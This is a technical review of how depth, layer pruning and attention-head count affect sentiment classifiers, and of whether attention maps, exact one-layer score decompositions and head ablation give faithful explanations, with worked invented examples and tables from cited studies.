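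A better training method can also make up for having fewer layers. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model to detect words that another network had replaced and to reconstruct words from their surroundings. It averaged 86.0 on the GLUE benchmark, compared with 83.5 for the ten-layer Ettin model of about the same size. GLUE covers much more than sentiment, but the result suggests that depth does not explain every difference between two published models.

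### Cutting layers off a trained model

To get a shallow classifier with the same pre-training as a deep one, researchers can remove the top layers of a pre-trained model and fine-tune the rest. Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pre-trained twelve-layer transformer, in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*. They fine-tuned on the full SST-2 training set and measured percentage accuracy on the validation set.

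| Layers kept | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 92.43 | 92.20 | 93.92 |
| 10 | 92.20 | 93.46 | 93.35 |
| 8 | 90.60 | 93.00 | 92.78 |
| 6 | 90.25 | 91.97 | 92.20 |

With half their layers removed, BERT misclassified 19 more sentences and RoBERTa only two more. RoBERTa stayed within three points of its full accuracy even with nine of its twelve layers removed. DistilBERT's accuracy barely changed when it was cut from six layers to four, but fell from 90.37% to 87.50% with three.

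Removing the bottom layers reduced accuracy the most, and removing four or six layers worked best when they came from the top. Sajjad and colleagues think the lower layers do basic processing that every task needs, while the upper ones specialise in the pre-training task of predicting words.

Cutting layers from a pre-trained network takes little compute, but a network pre-trained at its final depth does better. Turc and colleagues compared the two approaches for six-layer models of width 768. The cut version of BERT scored 90.7% on the SST-2 test set, against 92.5% for the model pre-trained with six layers. On their sentence-implication task, the accuracy gap was largest for the shallowest models.

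In *Why Lift so Heavy?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2024) drew a more radical conclusion. They cut GPT2-XL, a 48-layer relative of GPT-2, to as few as one layer before fine-tuning, and its accuracy on SST-2 did not fall: it was 69.0% with all 48 layers, 74.2% with two and 72.9% with one. The accuracy of OPT, a 24-layer language model, rose from 64.3% to 69.2% when it was cut to one layer. But Yuan and colleagues used only 200 training examples per dataset, and all these scores are poor. Google's smallest BERT reaches 83.2% with two narrow layers after fine-tuning on the whole training set. The experiment shows that extra layers are wasted when fine-tuning fails to make use of them, but it is weak evidence about classifiers with enough training data.

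*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five large language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, leaving the feed-forward networks in place. The models then labelled reviews without any fine-tuning. Their sentiment accuracy changed erratically with the number of layers removed. The 36-layer Qwen-3 8B scored 91.9% on SST-2 when intact, 85.6% without four attention layers, 91.3% without eight and 80.0% without twelve. Explanations often became less faithful even where accuracy held up, so accuracy alone does not show that a pruned model can stand in for the original.

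### No layers at all

The shallowest option is a linear classifier with no transformer. It can represent a review by its TF-IDF values, which are high for words that occur often in that review but in few other reviews. Each word's contribution to the score is its TF-IDF value times its learned weight.

If single words are the only features, "not" pushes the score the same way whatever follows it, as in the invented classifier. Adding phrases of up to three words gives "not a good" and "not a bad" their own weights, so the model can label both films correctly. It still cannot connect "not" with a word further away.

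*From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) compared linear models of this kind with transformers on IMDb. The linear models used the 10,000 most informative words and phrases, and including phrases added nearly four points of accuracy. A linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, reached 89.6% accuracy, and logistic regression reached 88.9%. DistilBERT reached 92.6% and RoBERTa 93.0%.

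Six pre-trained layers therefore raised accuracy by about three points. The true gap may be larger, since the transformers received at most 128 tokens of each review, less than the median length. But both linear models beat all of Brown and colleagues' transformers, the best of which scored 88.0% on tokenized IMDb reviews. The set-ups differ, but a one-layer transformer trained from scratch seems to be less accurate and harder to interpret than a weighted list of phrases.

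### Which reviews a shallower model gets wrong

Shanto and colleagues found error rates of 18.9% on sarcastic reviews and 16.8% on reviews with complex negation, compared with 7.9% on standard reviews. One sarcastic example was "Just what I needed, another terribly written superhero movie". On reviews that mixed praise and criticism, the models tended to give the criticism more weight. But the study does not break these error rates down by model, so we cannot tell from them whether a linear or shallow classifier loses accuracy on negation, contrast or sarcasm.

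The best clue comes from Shanto and colleagues, who added a step that handled negation before classification. It raised the traditional models' F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, by 3.2 to 4.1 points, but raised the transformers' score by only one to two. This suggests that the transformers had already learned part of what the extra step supplied. It does not show how many layers they needed, and the experiments that vary depth report only overall accuracy. Sorting the sentences that six-layer BERT gets wrong and twelve-layer BERT gets right would be a simple way to find out.

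### Choosing a depth

For long, strongly worded reviews, a linear model is a sensible starting point, since a transformer adds only about three points of accuracy. If that gain matters, six pre-trained layers provide most of it. Using fewer than four layers saves little more time and risks a clear loss of accuracy, unless the full model has more layers than the task requires, as RoBERTa does.

Different models are suitable when the aim is to find out whether depth affects explanations. RoBERTa with twelve layers and the same network cut to six make a good pair, because they share their pre-training and one classifies only two more sentences correctly than the other. Brown and colleagues' six-layer and one-layer models give a sharper contrast in depth at nearly equal accuracy, but nobody would choose either for its predictions.

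## Reading a one-layer classifier directly

A classifier with one attention layer and only linear steps after it needs no separate explanation method, because its score is a sum with one term for each word in each head, and anyone with the weights can compute those terms. Lopardo and colleagues analyse a classifier of this kind. It has a set of attention heads and a linear layer that turns the attention output at [CLS] into a score, with no feed-forward network, residual connection or layer normalization. They trained it on 20,000 IMDb reviews, using 128-dimensional embeddings and 64-dimensional keys and values.

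### The score as a sum

If $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight that [CLS] gives to position $t$ and $v_t$ is the value vector there, the output of a head is $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. The linear layer multiplies this output by a row of learned weights, $W_\ell$. Multiplying a sum by a row is the same as multiplying each term by it and then adding up, so with $K$ heads the score is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T_{\max}}\alpha_t^{(i)}\,\bigl(W_\ell^{(i)}v_t^{(i)}\bigr)$$

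The part in brackets is a single number, the value effect of position $t$ in head $i$. It equals the output the head would have if all its attention were on that position. The position's contribution is its attention weight times its value effect. The contributions, averaged over heads and summed over positions, equal the score exactly.

Both factors come from fixed tables. An embedding is a word vector plus a position vector, and the value is a linear function of the embedding, so the value effect is one number for the word plus one for the position. The same is true of the raw attention score, because [CLS] has the same embedding, and therefore the same query, in every review. Each head therefore has two numbers for every word in the vocabulary and two for every position, or about 363,000 numbers in total for 30,000 words, 256 positions and six heads. As with Lipton's large linear model,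 the prediction for a short review uses only a few of them.

When a review fills fewer than 256 positions, part of its score comes from the filler in the remaining ones. The sum includes all 256 positions, and filler gets attention and has value effects just as words do. Many implementations give filler zero attention, but this model does not, so a complete printout needs an extra line for filler.

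### "The plot was terrible"

Suppose a classifier with one head reads "The plot was terrible", with the invented numbers below. For simplicity, [CLS] and filler get no attention.

| Word | Attention weight | Value effect | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| was | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| terrible | 0.3 | −2 | −0.60 |

The score is −0.61, so the label is negative, and the logistic function gives the positive label a probability of about 35%. "Terrible" supplies 98% of the score. "The" gets half of the head's attention, more than any other word, but contributes nothing because the final layer maps its vector to zero. A plot of the attention weights would make "The" look like the most important word.

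Something similar happens in real networks. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, compared attention weights in pre-trained BERT with the lengths of the vectors that the weights multiply. Special tokens, commas and periods got very large weights, but their vectors were short, so they added little to the output. For [SEP], a token that BERT uses to separate texts, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. Common words in general had shorter vectors than rare ones, while their attention weights were hardly related to how common they were. BERT apparently limits the influence of words like "the" through the values, which an attention map leaves out. (A vector's length is still a cruder measure than a value effect, since it has no sign and a long vector may have nothing to do with the label.)

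Training can also align attention with contribution. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) studies a one-layer classifier that uses the same embeddings as keys and values. When the embeddings are trained for one step and the [CLS] vector is then trained until it converges, attention provably selects the words that predict the label. Classifiers trained on IMDb and Yelp reviews behaved much as predicted. The mismatch in the example is therefore not inevitable, and one has to look at the value effects to know whether it has occurred.

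### How softmax ties the words together

A word's attention weight depends on every other word in the review, so the model is not a linear word-count model, even though its sum looks like one. The weights in the example are in the ratio 5 : 1 : 1 : 3. Deleting "The" raises the weights of the other three words to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The score doubles to −1.22, even though "The" had contributed zero to it.

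For one head, if deleting a word does not change the other words' position vectors, the new score is

$$f_{-t}=\frac{f-\alpha_t w_t}{1-\alpha_t}$$

where $w_t$ is the value effect of the deleted word. Deleting "plot" gives −0.67, which is also more negative than before, although "plot" had a negative contribution. It was milder than the average of the words around it, so its presence softened the score. A contribution is a share of the score that the classifier actually computed, and it does not predict what the score would be without the word. Other methods make different compromises here: gradient scores and, for long texts, the scores of the word-removal method LIME both contain the same product of attention and value effect, as Lopardo and colleagues prove, but they add further terms.

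*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that this dependence is unavoidable. An additive model gives each word a fixed weight, or one fixed weight per position, and adds the weights up. When a transformer's input is one word repeated, the head averages identical vectors, so the output stays the same however many times the word appears, while an additive model's output changes with each repetition. In the example, "terrible" and "terrible terrible terrible" both score −2. The only exceptions are trivial functions that are constant or depend on the first word alone.

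The proof leaves out position vectors, which could in principle let a network count repetitions. Leemann and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary transformers, with position vectors, on artificial texts whose labels followed a linear rule. The transformers' output hardly changed with length on test texts that just repeated "perfect", whereas small fully connected networks learned the rule well. Adding layers to the transformers made no difference, and the proof extends to any number of layers, so this obstacle to simple explanations is no worse in a deep classifier than in a shallow one.

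Their remedy is to give each word two scores. The value is what the word would score alone, and the importance determines how much attention it gets when other words are present. For a one-head classifier without position vectors, these scores describe the model exactly, and one can recover them without seeing the weights. A vocabulary of $n$ words takes $2n-1$ runs, which is seven for the four words here. Running "terrible" alone gives its value, −2. Running "The terrible" gives −0.75, so "terrible" got three eighths of the attention and "The" got the rest. Two more pairs and three more single words complete the table. Leemann and colleagues found this minimal procedure numerically unstable and used more runs.

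In a real film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. In the invented case, "The" has high importance but no value. The word contributes little in both cases, and both scores are needed to see why.

With two heads, softmax can produce negation. Suppose "good" has a value effect of 4 in head A and −2 in head B, "bad" has the opposite values, and "not" has zero in both. "Not" gets nine times as much attention as the adjective in head A and the same amount in head B.

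| Text | Output of head A | Output of head B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| not good | 0.4 | −1 | −0.3 |
| bad | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| not bad | −0.4 | 1 | 0.3 |

All four labels are correct, although "not" contributes nothing in either head. Instead, "not" absorbs attention in head A, so head B determines the label. The printed sum for "not good" assigns the entire −0.3 to "good". The arithmetic is correct, but a reader would probably conclude that the classifier treats "good" as a negative word. The mechanism is crude, since "not" affects every other word in the review in the same way, regardless of which one it negates. Still, the example shows that an exact decomposition can put one word's effect in another word's row.

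### What a feed-forward network changes

A BERT layer has three parts that Lopardo and colleagues' classifier lacks. Two of them, the residual connection and layer normalization, mostly preserve the sum of word contributions. The residual connection adds the original [CLS] vector, which is the same for every review, so it only shifts the score by a constant. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its spread. The divisor depends on the whole review but is the same for every word in it, so the contributions keep their signs and order.

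The feed-forward network, by contrast, receives the words already mixed. Leemann and colleagues write everything after attention in a one-layer transformer as a function of the [CLS] embedding and the weighted sum of value vectors. If the network is nonlinear, its output generally does not split into one term per word.

For example, suppose "dull" and "slow" each add −0.4 to one of the numbers in the attention output. A unit in the feed-forward network lowers the score by the amount this number falls below −0.5, and otherwise does nothing. Together the words bring the number to −0.8, so the unit lowers the score by 0.3. If either word's −0.4 is removed, the unit does nothing. By that test each word is responsible for the whole 0.3, which adds up to twice the actual effect. One could split the credit equally or in some other way, but the weights do not determine which split is right.

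Even with a feed-forward network, a single layer is easier to interpret than a stack of layers. The sum is still exact up to the feed-forward network, and each of its terms still belongs to one word. Words can affect each other only at the [CLS] position, through the softmax in each head, the shared divisor in layer normalization and the feed-forward network. A reader who wants to know how "dull" and "slow" interact needs to examine only these places, though that may mean checking 2,048 units, as in the sentiment models of Brown and colleagues.

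### Attention maps for two reviews

Brown and colleagues argue that their wide one-layer classifiers are easier to interpret than deep ones because there is only one layer to inspect. The number of attention weights that can affect the prediction supports their argument. When a classifier reads the label from [CLS], only the attention weights at [CLS] matter in its last layer. The one-layer model has 48 heads, so a 500-token review gives 24,000 of these weights. In the six-layer model, the weights at every position can also matter in the 40 heads of the first five layers, which adds 40 × 500 × 500, or 10 million.

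But having fewer weights to inspect does not mean that they explain the prediction. Brown and colleagues' evidence is a set of attention maps for two similar reviews they wrote themselves. The classifier labelled one strongly negative, which they attribute to the attention on "terrible". It labelled the other weakly positive, and "terrible" again received attention, but the largest weight was on "The". Brown and colleagues conclude that the model was uncertain because it did not treat the word "loved" as important.

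The attention map fits at least three other accounts:

- "The" has no value effect, and by absorbing attention it shrinks the contributions of all the other words, as it does in "The plot was terrible".
- "The" has a small positive value effect and produced the positive label itself.
- "Loved" has so large a value effect that it decided the label with little attention.

Brown and colleagues could have narrowed these down by computing the contributions that enter the feed-forward network, or by deleting "The" and running the classifier again, but they did neither. The explanation for the first review is more plausible, since "terrible" is an obvious reason for a negative label, but they did not test whether it is faithful either. Their claim about interpretability may be true, but two attention maps are very little evidence for it.

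### The dispute over attention as explanation

Whether attention weights explain predictions had been in dispute since Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the idea in *Attention is not Explanation* on classifiers that were not transformers. Most of their models had a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The vector at "plot" may therefore already contain information about "terrible" when attention averages the vectors. They also tested a simple encoder that processes each word separately, so each vector contains information about only that word, as in the first layer of a transformer.

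They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance. For each review, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with rankings by gradient and by how much removing each word changed the output. Kendall's τ measures the agreement and is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranges in the table cover reviews with negative and positive predictions.

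| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, word removal | Separate words, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means that about two-thirds of word pairs appear in the same order in both rankings. A τ of 0.65 means that about five-sixths do.

Part of the better agreement in the last column comes from how Jain and Wallace computed gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so with an encoder that keeps words separate, the gradient for a word has its attention weight as a factor. The word-removal measure has no such factor, but it also agreed much better with attention when the encoder kept words separate. Averaged over their datasets, τ was about 0.375 higher than with the BiLSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM weakens the agreement because its vectors mix words while the attention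 map still assigns each weight to a single word.

Their second test was whether different attention would have changed the prediction. They kept the rest of the model fixed, replaced the attention weights and recalculated the output. In one negative film review, the original attention was concentrated on "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive label at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Across their datasets, they often found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible but gave nearly the same output. They conclude that an attention map cannot show why the model made its prediction, since a very different map would have given the same prediction.

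Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first test but object to the second. The model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so it would not produce the weights that someone inserts by hand. Searching separately for each review also makes the task too easy, because an average IMDb review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. And even if another explanation exists, the original may still be valid.

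Wiegreffe and Pinter made the test harder by training a second model to match the first model's predictions while giving different attention weights across the whole dataset. On IMDb, the second model reached an F1 score of 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. The two models' attention weights differed by an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615, where the maximum is about 0.69. The experiment confirmed that such models exist, but they were harder to find than Jain and Wallace's hand-inserted weights suggest.

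Their best evidence for attention comes from a different experiment. They took the attention weights from a trained model, fixed them, and used them in a new classifier that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify important words, they should improve the new classifier's predictions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
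| Learned by the new classifier | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM model | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to give different attention | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped the new classifier most, more than the weights it learned itself, and the altered weights made it worse. So ordinary attention contains information about which words matter for sentiment. This does not show that the first model relied on those words, because the second model predicted just as well with weights that are useless for picking out words. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the verdict depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations, and that their results should discourage anyone who hopes to find the one faithful explanation in attention weights. Kadem and Zheng's 2026 review of the dispute treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the model.

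Attention may be especially poor at explaining sentiment predictions. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced all the weights to be equal, F1 fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. If attention barely affects the labels, it cannot explain much about them. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that training a second model with different attention worked for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence implies another.

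The one-layer sum avoids some of this trouble. In "The plot was terrible", swapping the weights of "The" and "was" can give a very different attention map, but the score and all four contributions stay the same because both words have a value effect of zero. Contributions can still vary without changing the score in a long review with many negative words, where different weights could divide the same total differently among those words.

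*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reports experiments that also favour the product. Serrano and Smith set attention weights in trained classifiers to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the label changed. The classifiers had five or ten classes to choose from, which made the task harder than telling positive from negative. In models that assign attention weights to whole sentences, setting the largest of these weights to zero left the label unchanged for at least 84% of the test texts on every dataset.

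They then removed items one after another until the label changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared rankings by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of the two. In every model whose encoder mixed neighbouring words or sentences, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it lost on. The product often did slightly better than the gradient. In a classifier like that of Lopardo and colleagues, the gradient with respect to an attention weight is the value effect divided by the number of heads, so this product is the word's contribution.

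Serrano and Smith also trained versions with no encoder, in which attention weighs the plain word embeddings. Of their models, these are the closest to a one-layer transformer without a feed-forward network, although they did not test attention with several heads. Changing the label took far fewer removals than with an encoder, and ranking by attention worked at least as well as ranking by gradients. Ranking by the product of the two still often needed the fewest removals. However, in the models that weigh words directly, removing the BiLSTM-like encoder lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 45.4% on ten-class IMDb ratings and from 62.3% to 58.2% on five-class Yelp ratings.

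## What single attention heads show

Brown and colleagues' one-layer classifier has 48 attention maps, the same number as their six-layer model with 8 heads per layer, but none of its heads takes another head's output as input. Their main illustration shows only some of the 48 maps. Using just 8 heads would leave fewer maps but lower accuracy by 1.5 points. Smaller heads might make each map simpler.

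### Combining the maps

A reader with 48 maps will probably want to merge them into one. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) report in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that earlier work on translation models used either the average or the maximum weight over all heads. These can pick out different words. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a one-layer classifier with two heads and only linear steps after them reads "slow but funny", and [CLS] gets no attention.

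| Word | Head A | Head B | Average | Maximum | Value effect | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.35 |
| but | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| funny | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The average weight is highest for "but" and the maximum weight is highest for "slow". The largest contribution comes from "funny", which makes the score 0.15 and the label positive. A word's contribution here equals its average weight times its value effect only because both heads have the same value effects. Heads normally have different value effects, so one has to multiply each head's weights by its own value effects before adding the results. A merged map no longer contains the separate weights needed for this.

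Merging heads also hides disagreements between them. Head A's own output is −0.4 and head B's is 0.7, so they favour different labels. Voita and colleagues object that neither summary considers how much each head matters. In one of their models, the most important head in the first layer pointed to rare words, but its highest weight was usually low, so taking the maximum over heads would tend to miss it.

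Some maps may be mostly noise, because a softmax head must attend to something even if it detects nothing relevant. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds this in a theoretical model, where heads that don't focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones. A modified softmax reduced the problem by letting those heads lower their attention scores.

### What head size limits

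A head's size is the number of dimensions in its queries and keys. For a text of $n$ tokens, the raw attention scores form an $n \times n$ table whose rank is at most the head size, so every row is a combination of at most that many basic rows. In a head of size one, each score is the product of one number for the token that attends and one for the token it attends to. The scores in every row therefore put the tokens in the same order or its reverse. Such a head cannot make each word in "slow but funny" attend mostly to itself, because only the words at the two ends of the order can come first. A head of size two can do this by placing the three words around a circle.

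Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, prove a more general result for heads as wide as the embeddings. If the head size is at least the number of tokens and the embeddings are linearly independent, some choice of query and key matrices will produce any pattern of positive attention weights. If the head size is less than the number of tokens, no choice works for some embeddings and patterns. Their example has two tokens with the one-dimensional embeddings 1 and 0. The second token's query is always zero, so it gives both tokens the same score and must split its attention 50–50, which rules out a pattern such as 75–25.

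Changing the number of heads often has little effect on accuracy. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that in 24-layer BERT models of width 1,024, going from 8 heads of 128 dimensions to 32 heads of 32 lowered accuracy on a sentence-implication task from 85.0% to 84.4%. Having very few heads can also hurt performance. *SAS* (2025) tested text generators of width 768 with 1 to 96 heads. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, fell from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with 12, then rose again as the heads became smaller.

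The bottleneck does not matter for a one-layer classifier that reads its label from [CLS], because only the [CLS] row of the table counts and its query $q$ never changes. If $W_K$ is the key matrix, the raw score of a token with embedding $x$ is

$$q^{\top}W_Kx=(W_K^{\top}q)^{\top}x$$

apart from the usual scaling. The vector $W_K^{\top}q$ is fixed after training, so a head with a one-dimensional key can compute the same scores. If only linear steps follow, each value also reduces to one number, the value effect. One could therefore replace the 64-dimensional heads in Lopardo and colleagues' classifier with one-dimensional heads and leave every attention weight, contribution and prediction unchanged. The smaller heads would be no easier to explain, because the exact sum never used the other dimensions separately.

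Head size can matter if a feed-forward network follows. A head with four-dimensional values gives the network at most four independent numbers, which may leave fewer interactions to trace. But in deeper models, where every row of the table can matter, small heads might be harder to interpret. Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that a low-rank head cannot express every sparse pattern, and that other researchers have imposed sparse attention partly to make models more interpretable. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did not test whether larger heads improve explanations.

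### Testing a head by removing it

The doubts about attention maps as explanations also apply to the map of a single head. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that equally good solutions can have very different attention patterns in two-layer transformers, and extends the result to wider and deeper ones. Switching a head off is more informative than reading its map.

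Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which is normally 1 and is set to 0 to remove the head. To explain a sentiment prediction, one can compare the classifier's score and label with and without a given head. For "slow but funny", the score is 0.15, with head A contributing −0.2 and head B contributing 0.35. Removing A raises the score to 0.35, while removing B lowers it to −0.2 and changes the label to negative.

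Setting an output to zero may give the rest of the network inputs it never receives in normal use. Kadem and Zheng describe an alternative that replaces the output with its average over a dataset. This can give a different answer from zeroing, because it measures only what a particular review adds to the head's usual effect, not the whole effect. Suppose head B's average output over many reviews is 0.6. Replacing its output of 0.7 for this review with that average lowers the score only to 0.10, so the label stays positive. Head B favours the positive label in most reviews, and little of its output is specific to this one.

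The next step is to check whether other heads compensate for the one removed. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either may change little, while removing both changes a lot. In a one-layer classifier with only linear steps after attention, removing a head always changes the score by that head's contribution, but it may not change the label. For example, if two heads each add 0.5 to a score that is otherwise zero, removing one lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and the label stays positive.

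A feed-forward network can also keep a head's importance from showing in the score. Suppose the network limits the total positive evidence to 1 and two heads each supply 1. Removing either head changes nothing, but removing both lowers the evidence to zero. Detecting this requires removing heads in groups. With 48 heads, there are 1,128 pairs, which is a manageable number, but about 280 trillion possible groups, which is too many to test.

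To rank many heads quickly, Michel and colleagues use a gradient instead:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

This is the sensitivity of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ to the mask, averaged over texts $x$. Computing it for all heads takes one forward and one backward pass per text. Without the absolute value, a head that helps on some reviews and hurts on others could look unimportant. But the gradient only measures the effect of small changes while every other head is on, so it misses the redundancy in the last example, where both heads would score zero.

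### Most heads can go

Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a translation model. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only eight of the 96 heads in the encoder, and for four of those the translations improved. They then fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether one sentence implies another, and kept only the best head in one layer at a time. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any of the twelve layers.

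Removing heads throughout the network has a larger combined effect. On the same task, BERT could lose about 40% of its heads with no noticeable drop in accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that. On SST-2 it could lose up to 60%, leaving about 58 of its 144 heads. Classifying the sentiment of single sentences apparently takes fewer heads than judging whether one sentence implies another.

But if removing a head changes a review's score from 3 to 1, the label stays positive even though the head supplied most of the score. The 58 remaining heads may therefore be enough to classify reviews but not to explain what the original 144 did. One could explain the smaller classifier, which has fewer attention maps, in its own right, but Michel and colleagues did not test explanations.

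Voita and colleagues also asked what the surviving heads do. They studied translation from English and found three roles among the important heads. Positional heads nearly always gave their highest weight to the same neighbouring position. Syntactic heads pointed to grammatically related words, for example from a verb to its object, and one head in the first layer pointed to rare words. The team then gave each head a gate, added a penalty for open gates and continued training. An English–Russian model lost 38 of its 48 encoder heads for a drop of only 0.15 BLEU, a measure of translation quality on which it had scored about 30. Positional and syntactic heads were the last to go. (Kadem and Zheng's review reports that positional heads were among the least important, which contradicts the original paper.)

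Voita and colleagues got worse results when they trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned models. With the fewest heads, BLEU was 28.41, compared with 28.90 after pruning. Extra heads may be useful mainly during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that more heads consistently lowered the final loss on two artificial tasks, with heads of 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. It proposes that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so more heads make it likelier that one finds it. To get a classifier with few attention maps, it is probably better to train many heads and then prune than to start with a few.

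### Sentiment in RoBERTa's heads

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Hidden State of Language Models*, looked for sentiment in individual heads. They used a RoBERTa-base model that was fine-tuned on tweets and classified 89% of them correctly. For each head in the eleventh layer, they grouped the internal vectors of short tweets into two clusters without using the labels, then checked how well the clusters matched positive and negative sentiment.

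With k-means, a standard clustering method, nine of the twelve heads matched sentiment for 77–80% of the tweets, about as well as the whole layer. Heads 4, 5 and 6 reached 50–54%, close to chance. Xue and colleagues conclude that the layer does not need all its heads.

This is weak evidence about what the classifier uses. They removed no heads, so nine heads could contain sentiment information while the label depends on only one or two. A head that scores near 50% may still contain sentiment information, because clustering tends to find the largest differences between vectors, which may concern something else. On long tweets, for example, the whole layer scored 54% with k-means but 76% with another clustering method.

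Xue and colleagues also do not explain how they separated the heads. If they cut the layer's final vector of 768 numbers into twelve blocks of 64, the blocks would not correspond to heads, because the output matrix and feed-forward network have already mixed the heads' outputs. Removing heads 4 to 6 from this model, then three of the others, would better test the redundancy claim.

### Heads whose role depends on other heads

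A more recent method, *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025), finds groups of heads instead of testing them one by one. It leaves a trained model's weights unchanged and learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each head. The gates are fitted twice, once with a slight pressure to keep heads and once with a slight pressure to remove them. A head that stays on both times helps with the task, and one that stays off both times interferes. A head that stays on only under the pressure to keep it is irrelevant.

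Llama 3 language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were tested on syntax, common sense and mathematics, but not on sentiment. On the syntax and common-sense tasks, over 60% of the heads were irrelevant in a typical run, but the helpful heads changed from run to run. Over ten runs on the syntax task, about 70% of the heads helped at least once, but fewer than 2% helped every time. The models seem to contain several groups of heads that can each do the task, and a head's role depends on which others are active. If sentiment classifiers behave similarly, any list of important heads is only one of several possible.

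### One head with several jobs

Having fewer heads can also make each one harder to describe. As Voita and colleagues pruned their translation model further, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. An attention map from such a head would reflect position or grammar, depending on the sentence.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) shows the same problem in a small model that adds five-digit numbers. With two heads, each head attended to several pairs of digits and appeared to combine several tasks. With three, the attention patterns were distinct, and removing any head increased the loss. With four, two heads had the same pattern and seemed to share one task. The three-head model was the easiest to interpret, so the best number of heads depended on the task, and fewer was not always better.

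Nobody knows how many separate tasks sentiment classification involves, and a head may do one task on reviews with negation and another on plain praise. A test for this is to remove the head and measure the change in score separately for each kind of review. If the score rises by 0.5 on one kind and falls by 0.5 on the other, the average change over an equal mix is zero, even though the head affects the score on both.

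Researchers can sometimes describe a head's function from its weights alone. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used the language model GPT-4o to find patterns in how heads map words to other words. GPT-4o described a pattern for 60–96% of the heads in the middle and upper layers of two large text generators, but for only 20–60% in the early and last layers. In a human check, 80% of its judgements about whether a pattern existed were correct. These results do not support examining early layers, but the heads in a one-layer classifier might have clearer functions because its only layer also has to produce the label.

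### Do smaller heads give better explanations?

No published study seems to have varied head size and then measured how faithful or useful the explanations were. In the closest study, *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) kept a text generator's width at 512 and varied the number of heads, which also changed head size. They measured how much the heads' average attention patterns differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and their entropy, which is lower when attention is concentrated on fewer tokens.

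| Heads | Dimensions per head | Difference between heads | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.80 |

The smaller heads had more distinct and more concentrated patterns, and the loss did not rise. For interpretability, Kerce and Fox recommend at least 8 heads of at least 32 dimensions each. But distinct patterns may not be meaningful, and a concentrated map can still be unfaithful, as with "The plot was terrible". The architecture is also unusual because it restricts how heads exchange information, and the training texts were school materials. The differences in loss are hard to trust because the paper elsewhere reports a loss of 2.48 for a nearly identical model with six heads, compared with 2.84 in this experiment.

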